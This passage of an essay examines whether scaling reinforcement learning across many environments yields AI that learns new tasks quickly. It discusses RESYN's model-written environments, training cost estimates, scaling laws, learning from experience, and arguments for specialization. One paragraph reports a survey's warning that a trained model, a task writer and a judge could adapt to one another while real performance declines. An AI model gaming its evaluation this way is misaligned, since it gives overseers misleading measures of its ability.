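One weakness in the comparison with text is that somebody has to choose RL tasks and find a way to score them, which favors subjects like mathematics and programming. Developers could collect text without deciding which subjects a model needed, because people had already written about almost everything for their own reasons. Amodei's remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says models already generalize substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but gives no figures. Yin and colleagues found only partial transfer of this kind, from mathematics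 to conversation.

### Tasks written by a model

If models could write the training tasks, the number of tasks would no longer be limited by how many people can write. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *RESYN*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100 topic keywords and had it write environments in Python. Each environment generates problems at five levels of difficulty and includes a program that checks the answers. In one, the problem is to find the route across a grid of numbers with the smallest total, moving only right or down. The environment computes the correct answer by calculating the smallest total for reaching each cell in turn.

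A model then judged the environments, and the researchers discarded those that still failed after revision or did not get harder at higher difficulty levels. This left 418 environments, which produced 16,000 training problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems with reinforcement learning.

| Score, % | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 65.9 | 75.2 |
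| BBEH (a harder version) | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8 | 14.0 |

Mathematics scores rose although the researchers had supplied no mathematics training data. When they used more environments but kept the total number of problems the same, the results were substantially better, which supports the idea that variety helps, and not just quantity.

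The BBH result is less independent than the others, because a model generated many of the keywords after being shown one problem from each BBH task. Keywords of one or two words are very unlikely to leak answers, but they could steer the training towards the test's topics. The Qwen2.5 family also includes the model that improved with random rewards, so some of the gains may come from strengthening behaviour the model already had.

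The researchers also ran a test that bears more directly on learning speed, giving both versions of the model zero, one or three worked examples before each BBH problem. The original model improved with each increase in examples, while the trained model did not improve consistently. The trained model was still better overall, and without any examples it beat the original with three. The researchers suggest that the model can do worse following someone else's method than using its own. That may be right, but training still made the model better at solving problems without clearly making it better at learning from examples.

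Javed objects that people still have to decide which generated data is good. People played a fairly small part in this experiment. They wrote the criteria, filtered the topics and added some keywords. However, Claude was much stronger than the model being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that a leading model could write useful tasks for itself.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes how training could go wrong when models write the tasks. The tasks might become repetitive or impossible, or the simulated environments might stop resembling the real ones. If models also judge the answers, the model in training, the task writer and the judge could adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines.

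### What wider training would cost

Barnett and colleagues estimated how much material this training would need. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If each takes a person five minutes, the total is

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3,000,000 minutes, or about 5.7 years

without a break. The reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Matching what leading companies spent on pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the model reused each problem as often as before, it would need tasks worth about 6,000 years of human work. Barnett and colleagues consider roughly 10,000 years a reasonable estimate, given the uncertainties.

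They compare this with the work that went into a large video game such as *GTA V*. But their years are continuous, so 6,000 of them equal about 26,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. They still think the expansion makes economic sense, because computation accounts for most of the cost of training.

Amodei says that scores on many kinds of RL task rise log-linearly with training. If C is the amount of training, the score is roughly

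S = a + b log₁₀ C

so each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, b. Suppose a model scores 40% and b is 10. Reaching 70% would take 1,000 times as much training. The relationship says nothing about tasks the model did not practise, and Patel noted that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the one for pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because each attempt provides so little information. Sutskever points out that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single score. If the score is only pass or fail and the chance of success is p, the average information it carries is

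H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model one bit of information per attempt when it succeeds half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer to learn from at every word.

A value function estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks that anything they can achieve is also possible without them, only more slowly. Faster training would therefore not solve the generalization problem that worries him most.

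Patel asked Sutton a related question from the philosopher Toby Ord. DeepMind had to train its program MuZero separately for each game, and Ord wondered whether rewards carry too little information for a system to learn more than one thing at a time. Sutton replied that MuZero's designers had not tried to make one agent for all the games. He added that an agent can learn from everything it observes, not only from the reward.

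Sutskever predicted in 2025 that 100 times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything. In January 2026, Kourabi and Dylan Patel, who writes for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in capability came from using more computation for reinforcement learning. The later jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores looks larger than Sutskever's prediction would suggest, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of it came from reinforcement learning.

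### Learning from experience instead

Sutton criticizes training a model on tasks that people prepare, after which it stops learning. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, want more reinforcement learning of a different kind, and their 2025 paper describes agents that would keep learning for years from the results of their own actions. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, not on an expert's opinion of its advice. A neural network would select the measurements that fit the user's goal and adjust that selection in response to feedback.

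Silver and Sutton argue that a fixed procedure for generating training data will soon fall behind an improving agent. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and then generated a hundred million more. But a formal system could check AlphaProof's proofs. Advice about exercise is harder to check, because a person's heart rate changes for many reasons and the advice may take months to have an effect.

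Letting a model learn continually also risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills. In the 2026 interview, Sutton proposed giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most would barely change, and regularly adding new units with random weights. He hopes to make this work within a couple of years, but the plan is not yet evidence that experience will succeed where prepared tasks fail.

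Sutton also said that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Several ARC-AGI-3 agents seem to do this when they write a program that predicts the game and use it to search for winning moves. Javed qualified Sutton's claim by saying that no system does so with abstractions it discovered itself. In Nvidia's agent, the language model selected which facts about a game to track, although its designers had told it to build a predictive program.

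All of these people have a stake in the answer. Sutton and Javed have founded a company called Oak Lab, and according to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sutskever, Amodei and the Mechanize researchers also have companies whose plans depend on their predictions. Sutton has become blunter and now calls the use of synthetic data "a big mistake". Amodei says he still holds the view he wrote down in 2017, that a few basic ingredients such as computation and broad data matter far more than clever methods.

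### Specialization as the aim

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author reject general intelligence as a goal. They argue, much as Yampolskiy did, that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better.

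Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would act well in every computable environment. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, but we can't infer from either how quickly a person or a model would learn an unfamiliar job.

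One argument for specialization is that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. This argument draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem counts all possible problems equally, including those with no pattern to learn, so it implies little about the much smaller set that people care about. Dividing resources among tasks is also less wasteful when practice on one helps with another, as it often did in the transfer experiments.

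Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed people at any important task, so they are not defending fixed systems like AlphaZero. They would measure this AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. They expect to build it with self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, and with models that predict how the world will behave. They disagree with Amodei about the goal and the method, but they would accept much the same test of success.

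### Where the predictions differ

The most direct test would train copies of one model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 kinds of environment, with the same total computation for each copy. Researchers would count how many examples or attempts each copy needed to learn a new kind of task. Mechanize's forecast implies that this number should fall steeply as variety increases. If the sceptics are right, copies trained on more kinds of environment would start with higher scores on tasks similar to their training, but would need about as much practice as the other copies on the rest.

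The new tasks would have to differ from the training tasks in format as well as content. Researchers might invent a craft or a set of office procedures after training ends and keep it private. Chollet's account predicts that a model would fail even simple tasks if they were unfamiliar enough, while Amodei's predicts that it would usually cope.

Companies' spending on training environments should also provide evidence. If wide training produces quick learners, a model should eventually be able to learn new software from a manual and a few tries. If each new profession still requires thousands of specially built tasks, Sutton's view will look more plausible, even if the finished models are excellent.

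Sutton and Amodei also disagree about whether a model's weights must keep changing after training. Sutton thinks they must, while Amodei thinks a model with fixed weights can learn a great deal from a context of about a million words. An employer could test this by giving a model the same job for six months, with access to its notes and past work, and comparing its mistakes with those of a new human employee. If Sutton is right, the person should keep improving long after the model stops.
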